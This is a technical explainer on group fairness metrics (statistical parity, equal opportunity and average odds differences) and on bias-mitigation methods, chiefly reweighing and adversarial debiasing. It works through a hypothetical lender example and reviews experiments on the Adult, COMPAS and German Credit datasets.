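# Comparing reweighing, adversarial debiasing and learned fair representations on group and individual fairness

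## The three group gaps and how to compute them

Banks, employers and courts use statistical models to predict who will repay a loan, do well in a job or commit another crime. A model that learns from past records can reproduce the inequalities in them. Group fairness means that groups, such as men and women, have equal rates, such as the share of applicants who get a loan. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar decisions. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, that researchers on educational testing proposed close relatives of the group measures in the 1960s and 1970s.

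Three standard methods are meant to narrow the differences between groups. Reweighing changes the weights of the training examples. Adversarial debiasing trains a classifier against a second model that predicts each person's group. Learned fair representations (LFR) recode people's data to hide their group. Most comparisons of these methods use some version of three measures: the statistical parity difference (SPD), the equal opportunity difference (EOD) and the average odds difference (AOD).

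### From decisions to a table of outcomes

A binary classifier sorts people into two classes using their features, the data it has about them. It usually computes a score first, such as an estimated chance of repayment, and then applies a cut-off. One class is favourable to the person, such as getting a loan, getting a job or not being labelled a likely reoffender.

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that defines the groups under comparison. Which attributes deserve protection depends on the application and often on the law. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, forbids creditors to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. The privileged group is the one that the data or the model favours over the other, unprivileged group.

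A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In the privileged group, 500 applicants have a high credit score, 400 a middle score and 100 a low one. In the unprivileged group, the numbers are 100, 400 and 500. The probability of repayment is 0.8 for high scorers, 0.5 for middle scorers and 0.2 for low scorers, regardless of group. The lender approves everyone whose probability of repayment is at least 0.5. This cut-off minimizes mistakes if rejecting a good borrower and lending to a bad one count as equally serious.

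So the lender approves 900 people in the privileged group and 500 in the unprivileged group. The expected number of repayers in the privileged group is 500 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.2 = 620, of whom 600 are approved. The same calculation for the unprivileged group gives 380 expected repayers, of whom 280 are approved.

| | Privileged group | Unprivileged group |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (true positives) | 600 | 280 |
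| Approved, would default (false positives) | 300 | 220 |
| Rejected, would repay (false negatives) | 20 | 100 |
| Rejected, would default (true negatives) | 80 | 400 |
| Selection rate | 900/1,000 = 0.90 | 500/1,000 = 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 600/620 = 0.97 | 280/380 = 0.74 |
| False positive rate | 300/380 = 0.79 | 220/620 = 0.35 |

The true positive rate is the share of applicants approved among those who would repay, and the false positive rate is the share approved among those who would default. "Positive" here means favourable to the applicant. Credit analysts often use it to mean a predicted default, which swaps false positives with false negatives. Barocas and colleagues warn in *Classification* that this often causes confusion.

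Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is (600 + 80 + 280 + 400)/2,000 = 0.68, and no rule that uses the credit score alone can beat it. Accuracy is also exactly 0.68 within each group, so a lender that compared only the two groups' accuracy would find nothing wrong. Each group has 320 mistakes, but good borrowers turned away account for 20 of them in the privileged group and 100 in the unprivileged group.

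### The three gaps

Write Ŷ = 1 for the favourable decision, Y = 1 for a person who deserves it (here, who would repay), A = 0 for the unprivileged group and A = 1 for the privileged group. TPR and FPR stand for the true and false positive rates. The definitions that Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, set out for IBM's fairness toolkit then read:

SPD = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

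EOD = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

AOD = ½ × [(FPR for A = 0 − FPR for A = 1) + (TPR for A = 0 − TPR for A = 1)]

All three subtract the privileged group's figure from the unprivileged group's. Zero is ideal, a negative number means the privileged group fares better, and a positive number means the unprivileged group does. For the lender, SPD is 0.50 − 0.90 = −0.40 and EOD is 0.74 − 0.97 = −0.23. The false positive rates differ by −0.43, so AOD is the mean of −0.43 and −0.23, or −0.33.

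SPD doesn't depend on who would repay, so it can also be computed for a dataset by using the recorded outcomes in place of a model's decisions. In the loan example, the repayment rates are 0.38 and 0.62, a difference of −0.24, so the gap in the lender's decisions is larger than the gap in the outcomes they predict. The cut-off widens the gap because it turns a middle scorer's even chance of repaying into a certain approval, and a low scorer's 0.2 chance into a certain rejection. Some studies instead report the ratio of the two selection rates, called disparate impact. Here it is 0.56, well below the 0.8 that some scholars connect with the "80 percent rule" in American discrimination law.

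EOD and AOD are based on two conditions that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They saw two problems with requiring equal selection rates. A lender could meet that requirement while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The requirement also rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups differ in their outcomes. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the 620 and 380 people who will repay, and its SPD would still be −0.24. A perfect predictor always meets the two conditions Hardt and colleagues proposed. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. EOD measures the distance from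 equal opportunity, and AOD is an attempt to summarize the distance from equalized odds in one number.

The gaps depend on the cut-off as well as the scores. Middle scorers repay exactly half the time, so a lender who rejected them all would be just as accurate. Selection rates would drop to 0.50 and 0.10, SPD would stay at −0.40 and AOD at −0.33, but EOD would almost double, to −0.43. Two models with the same accuracy and SPD can therefore treat creditworthy people in the unprivileged group quite differently, so it is better not to rely on a single gap.

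### Rival definitions of the average odds difference

The signed average in the formula above is flawed because differences in the true and false positive rates offset each other when they have opposite signs. Suppose a second lender approves only the high scorers in the privileged group, but approves 454 of the 1,000 applicants in the unprivileged group at random. In the privileged group, the true positive rate is 400/620 = 0.65 and the false positive rate is 100/380 = 0.26. In the unprivileged group, both rates are 0.45 because random selection doesn't depend on whether an applicant would repay. The differences are −0.19 and +0.19, so the signed AOD is zero, even though the lender rejects a larger share of repayers and approves a larger share of defaulters in the unprivileged group.

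Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, take the absolute value of each difference before averaging, so positive and negative differences can't cancel. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, average first and then take the absolute value, which makes the result non-negative but still lets differences of opposite sign cancel.

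| Definition of AOD | First lender | Lottery lender |
|---|---|---|
| Signed average of the two differences | −0.33 | 0.00 |
| Absolute value of the signed average | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Average of the absolute differences | 0.33 | 0.19 |

IBM's AIF360 toolkit includes both the signed version, called "average odds difference", and the safer average of absolute differences, called "average odds error". Its documentation says that a value of 0 for the signed version "indicates equality of odds", which is untrue of the lottery lender. In April 2024, a user filed an issue with AIF360 complaining that the signed metric "is wrongly represented as an equalized odds relaxation". The Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference* similarly cautions that averaging can mask disparities that compensate for each other.

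Readers should therefore check which formula produced a published AOD before comparing it with one from another source. Absolute values also hide the direction of a gap, and this affects SPD and EOD too, since both of these studies report all their gaps without a sign. A method that moved a gap from −0.10 to +0.10 would seem to have had no effect, even though it had reversed which group the model favours. The simplest remedy is to report the differences in true and false positive rates separately, with their signs.

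### Why three zeros do not make a good model

A lender that rejects everyone has a selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate of zero in both groups, so SPD, EOD and AOD are all zero under every definition. The gaps are also zero for a lender that approves everyone, and Hardt and colleagues mention such constant predictors as a trivial way to satisfy equalized odds. A method that pushes selection rates close to zero in both groups therefore also closes the gaps. A smaller reduction may not close them. The stricter cut-off described earlier lowered both selection rates by 0.40 without changing SPD.

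Accuracy can reveal that a model is rejecting everyone, but how clearly depends on the data. In the loan example, half of all applicants would repay, so rejecting everyone lowers accuracy from 0.68 to 0.50. In the Adult dataset, a standard test set of census records where the favourable label is a high income, 75.2% of people have the unfavourable label. A model that gives nobody the favourable label would therefore have an accuracy of 0.75, and all three gaps would be zero.

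A row of zeros is also suspect because a useful model cannot close all three gaps when the groups repay at different rates. A group's selection rate equals its true positive rate times its share of repayers, plus its false positive rate times its share of defaulters. Suppose the lender achieved the same true positive rate t and the same false positive rate f in both groups. It would select 0.62t + 0.38f of the privileged group and 0.38t + 0.62f of the unprivileged group, so SPD would equal −0.24 × (t − f). This is zero only if t = f, which means the lender approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers and the credit score does not help tell them apart. Barocas and colleagues prove more generally in *Classification* that when a yes-or-no outcome is more common in one group than in the other, no classifier with any predictive value can equalise selection rates and both error rates.

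The conflict can be large in real lending data. The same chapter applies several approval rules to the credit scores of about 174,000 people, using statistics from 2003 that the US Federal Reserve published in 2007. A bad loan is assumed to cost the lender six times what a good one earns. Under the rule that equalised approval rates across racial groups, the false positive rate for Black borrowers was more than three times that for Asian borrowers.

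### Why dropping the protected attribute leaves the gaps

Withholding the protected attribute from a model does not necessarily remove the gap between groups. The lender in the example uses only the credit score, yet its SPD is −0.40 because the score carries information about the group. Five of every six high scorers belong to the privileged group, and five of every six low scorers belong to the unprivileged group. Guessing an applicant's group from the score alone would be right 70% of the time.

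Hardt and colleagues use the term "redundant encodings" for other features that can predict the protected attribute. Each feature can be a weak predictor on its own. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to Pinterest, which had only a small correlation with being female in the United States, though a browsing history with many such weak signals can identify a person's gender fairly reliably. If a model used the protected attribute and a developer deletes that column, retraining tends to rebuild the same information from the remaining features. Chen and colleagues (2022) cite earlier work in which removing the attribute left unfairness at a similar level.

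How strongly the other features reveal the group also affects how much fairness methods change group gaps. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) ran seven methods on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, then tried to predict from properties of the data how much each method would change the equalized odds gap. On average, the most informative property was how well the other features predicted the protected attribute, although this mattered less for adversarial debiasing.

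The credit score can differ between groups without being merely a proxy for group membership. In the example, it predicts repayment equally well in both groups, and without it a lender could do no better than approve everyone, no one or a random selection, with an accuracy of 0.50. The gaps also do not explain why the scores differ. A lender that deliberately marked down one group and a lender that accurately recorded an inequality that arose elsewhere could produce the same table of outcomes, and therefore the same SPD, EOD and AOD.

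### Three places to intervene, and the data for testing

If deleting a column is not enough, a developer can intervene before, during or after training. Preprocessing changes the training data, and the developer can then train an ordinary classifier on the result. Reweighing and LFR both work this way. Adversarial debiasing is an in-processing method, which changes the training procedure. In-processing can preserve the most accuracy, because training optimizes accuracy and fairness together, but it requires access to the training pipeline and often suits only certain kinds of model. Postprocessing changes the outputs of a finished model. Its best-known form, which Hardt and colleagues developed, sets a different score threshold for each group. This needs no retraining and works even on a model whose inner workings are hidden. The usual objection is that it openly treats people differently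 by group, and the operator must know each person's group at the moment of decision.

AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), an open-source Python toolkit that IBM released in 2018, brings all of these together. It launched with nine methods for reducing bias, more than 70 metrics and loaders for seven datasets. Much of the later research uses its code. For example, 15 of the 17 method variants in the 2022 study by Chen and colleagues came from AIF360. Sharing code makes results easier to compare, but it can also spread a quirk in the toolkit, such as the name of its signed AOD, to many papers.

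Researchers use three of the toolkit's datasets most often. Fabris and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, reviewed 558 articles and counted 118 that used Adult, 81 that used COMPAS and 35 that used German Credit. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) also found these three to be the most used, with 48, 30 and 37 studies respectively. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) used AIF360's versions of all three plus a fourth dataset, and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) built all six of its test tasks from Adult, COMPAS and a credit-scoring dataset.

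| Dataset | Records in AIF360 | Favourable label | Privileged groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 | Men; white people |
| COMPAS | 6,167 | Did not reoffend | Women; white people |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good credit | Men; older people |

The Adult dataset comes from the March 1994 US Current Population Survey. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women have the high-income label. In Bellamy and colleagues' worked example, the training data have an SPD of −0.1974 before anyone trains a model. The task is artificial, since hardly anyone needs to predict from census answers whether a person earns more than $50,000. Both accuracy and the gaps also depend strongly on the income threshold.

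COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The dataset of the same name covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the tool scored in 2013 and 2014, and it became famous through a 2016 investigation of racial bias by the news organisation ProPublica. Its labels record whether the police arrested a person again within two years, not whether the person committed another crime. If officers patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, the error in the labels will differ by race. As Fabris and colleagues point out, a model with equal true positive rates on these labels may then still be unfair. EOD and AOD share this weakness because they treat the recorded outcome as the measure of what people deserve.

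German Credit holds loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. It contains only people who received a loan, so it does not show how rejected applicants would have behaved, which the loan example above assumes is known. The coding of sex is a worse problem. Women who are married, divorced or separated share a code with single men, so nobody can recover an applicant's sex from the data. Fabris and colleagues regard experiments that claim to do so as "noisy at best", but the 2022 and 2025 studies by Chen and colleagues both include a German Credit task with sex as the protected attribute. Age is usable, but its coding varies. Bellamy and colleagues compare old with young, whereas *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* compares people aged 25 to 60 with everyone else, so their SPDs for age are not comparable.

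Simson and colleagues have assembled 44 datasets as an alternative, with standard code for loading and splitting them. Most of the published evidence on the three methods still comes from the three older datasets.

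## Reweighing: giving training examples new weights

Reweighing changes how much each training example counts when a model learns, but leaves the features and labels unchanged. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) describe the version that toolkits now use, which they first proposed with a colleague in 2009. They reasoned that if group and label are unrelated in the training data, the decisions of a classifier trained on that data will probably be less related to group.

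### The formula and why it works

An example from group a with label y gets the weight

W(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

The numerator is the share of examples that would have this combination of group and label if the two were independent. The denominator is the share that actually has it. Combinations that are rarer than they would be under independence get a weight above 1, and more common ones get a weight below 1.

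Kamiran and Calders illustrate this with ten job applicants. Four of the five men were hired, but only two of the five women. Since half the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were hired, hired women would make up 30% of all applicants if hiring were independent of sex. They make up only 20%, so each hired woman gets a weight of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. Rejected women get 0.67, hired men 0.75 and the one rejected man 2.

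Adding up the weights proves that they remove the link between group and label. Out of n examples, n × P(a, y) have group a and label y, and their weights add up to n × P(a) × P(y). Summing this over both labels gives n × P(a), summing over the groups gives n × P(y), and summing over everything gives n. The weighted share of each combination is therefore the weighted share of its group times the weighted share of its label, which is the definition of independence. Each group also keeps its original share of the data, and the overall share of favourable labels stays the same. The proof only requires that every combination of group and label has at least one example.

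### The loan example, reweighed

Suppose the lender trains a model on its 2,000 applicants and knows who repaid. Each of the two groups has 1,000 applicants, and 1,000 applicants repaid overall. If repayment were independent of group, each combination of group and outcome would contain 500 people.

| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged, repaid | 620 | 500/620 = 0.81 | 500 |
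| Privileged, defaulted | 380 | 500/380 = 1.32 | 500 |
| Unprivileged, repaid | 380 | 500/380 = 1.32 | 500 |
| Unprivileged, defaulted | 620 | 500/620 = 0.81 | 500 |

The weighted repayment rate is now 0.50 in both groups, so the SPD of the training data has gone from −0.24 to zero.

A model that uses both credit score and group will learn the weighted share of repayers for each combination. For example, of the 400 middle scorers in the privileged group, 200 repaid and 200 defaulted. With weights, the repayers count as 161 people and the defaulters as 263, so the model estimates a repayment probability of 161/(161 + 263) = 0.38.

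| Credit score | True chance of repayment | Estimate, privileged | Estimate, unprivileged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Low | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

At the same cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves only the 500 high scorers in the privileged group. In the unprivileged group it approves 100 high scorers and 400 middle scorers, also 500 people, so SPD is zero. The true positive rates are 400/620 = 0.65 and 280/380 = 0.74, which makes EOD +0.09. The false positive rates are 100/380 = 0.26 and 220/620 = 0.35, also a difference of +0.09, so AOD is +0.09. Both gaps now favour the unprivileged group.

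Reweighing changes only the decisions for the 400 middle scorers in the privileged group, who all lose their loans. Nobody in the unprivileged group gains one. Half of those 400 would have repaid and half would have defaulted, so the lender makes 200 new mistakes and avoids 200 old ones, and accuracy stays at 0.68. If middle scorers repaid 55% of the time, reweighing would change the same decisions but lower accuracy from 0.70 to 0.68.

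Kamiran and Calders show that closing the gap usually lowers accuracy. By their theorem, a lender with perfect foresight would have to lose 0.12 in accuracy to remove its SPD of −0.24. Real models are unsure about many people, and changing the least certain decisions lowers accuracy only slightly at first. The loan example is an extreme case because the model is completely unsure about 400 people in each group.

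### How the weights shift a model's estimates

The weights multiply the odds of repayment (the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting) at every credit score by 0.81/1.32 = 0.61 in the privileged group and by 1.63 in the unprivileged group. In this example, the lender would make the same decisions if it kept the true probabilities but used group-specific thresholds, approving people above 0.62 in the privileged group and above 0.38 in the unprivileged group.

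Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the general rule for logistic regression, a common model that adds up weighted features to get the logarithm of the odds. If group membership is one of the features, reweighing shifts the log-odds of everyone in group a by

logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | A = a), where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p))

For the lender's privileged group this is 0 − ln(0.62/0.38) = −0.49, and for the unprivileged group it is +0.49. The rule is exact only for large samples and a correctly specified model without a penalty on large coefficients. Reweighing moves each group towards the overall rate of favourable labels. A large group has more influence on that rate, so a small group usually has further to move.

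### A guarantee about the data, not the decisions

The proof above covers the weighted training data, but not the decisions of a model trained on them. If the lender's model does not use group membership as an input, it must pool the two groups at each credit score. The weighted share of repayers is then 0.74 for high scorers, exactly 0.50 for middle scorers and 0.26 for low scorers. The model makes the same decisions as it did without weights, so SPD is still −0.40, even though group and label are independent in the weighted training data.

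Kamiran and Calders would prefer that the model not use the protected attribute when making predictions, partly for legal reasons. Without it, the weights can still have an effect through other features that reveal the group, but the size of that effect is harder to predict.

Reweighing may also leave a gap in selection rates when the model has group membership as an input. Ionescu and colleagues simulated an event, such as an illness, that affected 10% of one group and either 7%, 10% or 13.5% of the other, and repeated each set-up 3,000 times. Where the rates differed, reweighing a logistic regression roughly halved the gap in selection rates, from 3.8 to 1.7 percentage points in one direction and from 4.1 to 2.1 in the other. The weights equalise the rate of positive labels in the weighted data, but the selection rate depends on how many people, counted without weights, score above the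 cut-off.

In the same simulations, the correction also raised errors in the group with the higher rate. When that group was a minority, the model missed 36.8% of its cases, up from 30.7%. Overall accuracy did not reveal this increase, since it changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in every set-up. With a decision tree, the miss rates of this minority and the other group were almost equal before reweighing and 4.3 percentage points apart afterwards. These simulations assume that the labels are correct. If the data undercount a group's cases, for instance because doctors screen its members less often, raising its estimates may correct an error.

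Reweighing assumes that if predictions approximate the labels reasonably well, independence in the labels should carry over to the predictions (*Through the Data Management Lens*, 2021). Some documentation presents this assumption as fact. According to the Holistic AI toolkit, for example, training with the weights "ensures that the learned model is free from discrimination". But the method's inventors, Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, list as a disadvantage of preprocessing that it gives "no guarantee about the degree of discrimination in the final classifier" (*Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, 2013). *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) proves a bound on the reweighed classifier's expected loss when the training data under-represent some people, but this bound concerns accuracy rather than the gaps.

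A developer therefore has to measure SPD on the model's decisions for new people. Measuring it on the weighted training data only checks whether the code computed the weights correctly.

### Learners that accept weights

Most training procedures add up a penalty for each error and look for the model with the smallest total. An example with a weight of 2 contributes twice its usual penalty. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on fairness methods, points out that the learning algorithm has to support weights. The reweighing function in Fairness.jl, a toolkit for the Julia language, stops with an error if the chosen model does not accept them, according to the toolkit's documentation, *Fairness Algorithms*.

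The alternative is resampling, in which the developer builds a new training set by drawing examples at random, with chances proportional to their weights. In each draw, an example with a weight of 2.4 is four times as likely to be picked as one with a weight of 0.6. The lender's new set would have about 500 people from each combination of group and outcome. Any learner can use the new set, but the draw adds randomness, leaves out some real examples and duplicates others. Kamiran and Calders also propose preferential sampling, which first trains a model to rank people and then duplicates or removes those closest to the decision boundary.

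Weights may have little lasting effect even on a learner that accepts them. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence a deep neural network early in training, but that the effect fades if the network can separate the training examples perfectly. Intuitively, a network that classifies every example correctly has hardly any penalties left for the weights to multiply. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later provided a theoretical explanation. Some kinds of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, restore part of the effect.

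*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) applied reweighting to deep networks that predict students' performance and found almost no change in the gap between groups, as measured by ABROCA. ABROCA compares how well a model ranks people within each group. Adding a constant to the log-odds of everyone in a group leaves that ranking unchanged, so ABROCA could stay the same even if many decisions changed.

### Small cells and several protected attributes

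Weights are unreliable when they depend on few people. In the hiring example, the weight of 2 comes from a single rejected man. If the employer had rejected two men instead of one, the weight for rejected men would have been 1.25. If it had hired all five men, there would be no rejected men to reweigh, and men's and women's hiring rates could be made equal only if rejected women had a weight of zero.

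This problem gets worse with several protected attributes. Kamiran and Calders considered only one attribute with two values, but neither the formula nor the proof needs this restriction. A developer can treat every combination, such as Black women, as a separate group. Two attributes with two values each then give eight cells instead of four, and some may be very small. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) reports this problem in the COMPAS data and describes repeating examples from rare subgroups to compensate.

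Correcting for each attribute separately avoids small cells but can miss a serious gap. Suppose an employer hires 80% of white women and Black men but 20% of Black women and white men, and the four groups are the same size. Men and women then have the same hiring rate, and so do Black and white applicants. The weights for sex and for race would all be 1, so reweighing would change nothing. Correcting for one attribute can also make another gap worse. Kamiran and colleagues warn that removing a gender gap may introduce an age gap.

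### No dial for the strength of the correction

The data fully determine the weights. This makes the method easy to use, and *Measuring Unfairness through Game-Theoretic Interpretability* (2019) chose it partly because there was nothing to tune. But a developer who wants a smaller SPD than reweighing produces, or a milder correction, has no setting to change. Fairness.jl's resampling version has a parameter called "factor", but it only sets the size of the new training set.

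One could add a tuning parameter λ, between 0 and 1, by using the weight 1 + λ(W − 1). The SPD of the weighted training data then shrinks smoothly to 1 − λ times its original value, but the decisions can change abruptly. In the loan example, any λ above zero pushes the privileged group's middle scorers just below the cut-off, so all 400 lose their loans at once. Later variants such as *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing* (2023) do have tuning parameters, which users must choose.

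### The original experiments and later use

Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on three main datasets. The first, Adult, covers 48,842 people. The second has 60,420 records from the 2001 Dutch census, and the task was to predict whether someone had a prestigious occupation. The third covers 1,994 American communities, classified by their rate of violent crime. Kamiran and Calders compared reweighing with the two forms of resampling and with "massaging", which changes the labels of borderline examples. For each method they trained decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and nearest-neighbour classifiers, and always tested them on unaltered data.

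On the Adult dataset, an ordinary decision tree selected men 16.48 percentage points more often than women, and removing sex from the data left the gap at 16.65. On the Dutch census data, removing sex reduced the gap from 34.91 to 17.92 points.

The paper presents reweighing's results in charts. On Adult, reweighing reduced the gap and kept accuracy high, but massaging and preferential sampling achieved a better trade-off. Preferential sampling cut the decision tree's gap on Adult from 16.48 to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. It may do better because it concentrates on people near the boundary, whose decisions are easiest to change, while reweighing gives the same weight to everyone with the same group and label. The experiments measured only accuracy and the difference in selection rates, so they don't show how the methods affected EOD and AOD.

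Reweighing nevertheless became a common baseline, helped by its inclusion in AIF360 and the good results that Bellamy and colleagues reported for it in 2018. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) uses it to represent preprocessing in a test on models for patients treated for opioid addiction. *FairReweighing* (2025) extends reweighing to models that predict a number instead of a class, and *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) replaces its formula with an evolutionary search for better weights.

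## Adversarial debiasing: training against a model that guesses the group

Reweighing corrects the training data but does not control how a model trained on them will behave. Adversarial debiasing instead acts on the model's predictions during training. It trains two models at once. The predictor estimates the outcome, such as repayment, and the adversary estimates each person's group from the predictor's output. If the adversary does better than chance, the output must differ between the groups, and the training procedure adjusts the predictor to make the adversary less accurate. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) introduced the version that fairness toolkits use.

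### What the adversary receives

The predictor can be any model that learns by gradient descent. Such a model has a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, so each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

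The adversary has its own weights, and its loss measures how badly it predicts the protected attribute. Its main input is the predictor's score, not the yes-or-no decision, because gradients cannot pass through a hard cut-off. Its other inputs depend on the kind of fairness the developer wants. For the loan example, the last two columns below show how often the best possible adversary would correctly guess an applicant's group, first without and then with access to the lender's estimate of repayment.

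| Goal | Input | People included | Correct without score | Correct with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Score | Everyone | 50% | 70% |
| Equalized odds | Score and true label | Everyone | 62% | 70% |
| Equal opportunity | Score | Only those who would repay | 62% | 70% |

For equalized odds, the true label already gives some information about the group, since 62% of repayers belong to the privileged group and 62% of defaulters to the unprivileged group. Changing the predictor cannot remove that information, so training removes only the group information that the score adds to the label. The groups may therefore still have different selection rates if their repayment rates differ.

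The adversary needs group labels only during training. The predictor usually also uses the protected attribute as a feature, though the method does not require this.

### The predictor's update

The adversary learns by ordinary gradient descent on its own loss. The predictor's update is more complicated. Let g be the gradient of the predictor's loss and h the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's weights. Each step moves the predictor's weights in the direction opposite to

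g − proj_h g − αh, where proj_h g = (g·h / h·h) h

The first term makes the predictions more accurate. The second removes the part of g that lies along h, so that gains in accuracy do not come from revealing the group. The third raises the adversary's loss, and the developer sets its strength through α.

Suppose the predictor has two weights, with g = (4, 3) and h = (1, 2). Then g·h = 10 and h·h = 5, so the projection is 2 × (1, 2) = (2, 4). Subtracting it from g leaves (2, −1), which is at right angles to h. With a learning rate of 0.01, the losses change by approximately these amounts:

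| Update | Vector | Predictor's loss | Adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | (4, 3) | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| g − h | (3, 1) | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| g − proj_h g | (2, −1) | −0.05 | 0 |
| g − proj_h g − 0.1h | (1.9, −1.2) | −0.04 | +0.005 |
| g − proj_h g − h | (1, −3) | +0.05 | +0.05 |

An ordinary gradient step lowers both losses, so the predictor becomes more accurate but its output also reveals more about the group. Subtracting h without using the projection halves the adversary's gain. The projection eliminates that gain, but also removes four fifths of the predictor's improvement. Adding the third term with α = 0.1 raises the adversary's loss while the predictor still improves, but with α = 1 the predictor gets worse.

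The projection alone would not be enough, because it prevents new information about the group from entering the predictions but does not remove what is already there. It is also never exact, because training estimates gradients from small random batches of people. Zhang and colleagues also used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight separately, and the rescaled step may no longer be at right angles to h.

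In an experiment with artificial data, each person has a group r, equal to 0 or 1, and a feature u that averages one unit higher in group 1. An ordinary logistic regression computed its log-odds as roughly 0.7u + 0.7r. When trained with an adversary for statistical parity, it computed 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. This new score has the same distribution in both groups because u − r does. The predictor used group membership to cancel the difference in u, much as reweighing shifts each group's log-odds. Without r as a feature, this logistic regression could have reached parity only by ignoring u.

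### The guarantee and its assumptions

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the trained predictor satisfies the chosen definition of fairness exactly. They first show that the score does not help the adversary once training converges. The adversary's loss cannot be higher than it would be without the score, because the adversary can always use weights that ignore the score. It cannot be lower either, because the predictor could then raise it by moving towards weights that give everyone the same score.

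The second part of the proof shows that the score must then be independent of the group. For the lender's two equally large groups, an adversary that sees neither the score nor the true label can achieve an average cross-entropy loss no lower than ln 2 = 0.693. Any dependence between score and group would let an ideal adversary get below 0.693, so if it cannot, the two are independent. With the lender's original scores, an ideal adversary would reach 0.548. For equalized odds, the corresponding benchmark is 0.664, the lowest loss achievable from the true label alone.

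The proof needs several assumptions:

- The adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's, which rules out misleading local optima.
- The adversary is powerful enough to find any relationship between its inputs and the group.
- Both models converge.

According to a footnote in the paper, the first assumption is "not satisfied in most use cases involving neural networks". The training sample must also be large enough for the result to hold for new people. The Alan Turing Institute's *Adversarial Debiasing* therefore tells practitioners that the method offers no formal guarantee of eliminating bias. The theorem does not guarantee a useful model either, because a predictor that gives everyone the same score satisfies its conclusion.

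### The original experiment on Adult

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute and equalized odds as the goal. They trained a logistic regression once with the adversary and once without, then tested both models on 16,281 people. The three gaps in the table are calculated from the paper's counts of correct and incorrect predictions.

| | Without debiasing | With debiasing |
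|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, everyone | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy, women | 92.9% | 89.4% |
| Accuracy, men | 82.6% | 82.1% |
| False positive rate, women | 0.025 | 0.065 |
| False positive rate, men | 0.092 | 0.070 |
| False negative rate, women | 0.449 | 0.446 |
| False negative rate, men | 0.367 | 0.435 |
| SPD | −0.172 | −0.100 |
| EOD | −0.082 | −0.011 |
| AOD | −0.075 | −0.008 |

EOD and AOD fell almost to zero, and accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points. The model correctly identified 327 of the 590 high-earning women, up from 325. EOD shrank because the model correctly identified fewer of the 3,256 high-earning men, 1,840 instead of 2,062. Wrong high-income predictions for women rose from 120 to 313.

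SPD fell by less, as expected from a model trained for equalized odds on data in which a larger share of men than women have high incomes. With a true positive rate of 0.56 and a false positive rate of 0.07 in both groups, the difference in shares alone would produce an SPD of about −0.09.

The remaining differences between men's and women's error rates were not statistically significant (p = 0.25 for false positives and 0.62 for false negatives). These tests account for chance in who ended up in the test data, but not for how much the results would change if the same model were trained again, which cannot be measured from one run of each version.

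The result also took some tuning. Early models got stuck in local minima and often ended up closer to statistical parity than to equalized odds. It helped to increase α with the square root of the step count and make the learning rate inversely proportional to the step count.

The design of the adversary may have contributed to the problem. It first computes

s = σ((1 + |c|) σ⁻¹(ŷ))

Here ŷ is the predictor's score, σ⁻¹ turns it into log-odds, σ turns log-odds back into a probability, and c is a number the adversary learns. A large c pushes s towards 0 or 1, so s approximates the decision at a cut-off of 0.5. With c = 9, for example, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.98. The adversary then predicts the group from a weighted sum of s, sy and s(1 − y), plus a constant, where y is the true label. Because the label is always multiplied by s, it barely affects the prediction when s is near zero. For rejected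 people, the adversary therefore works like one for statistical parity.
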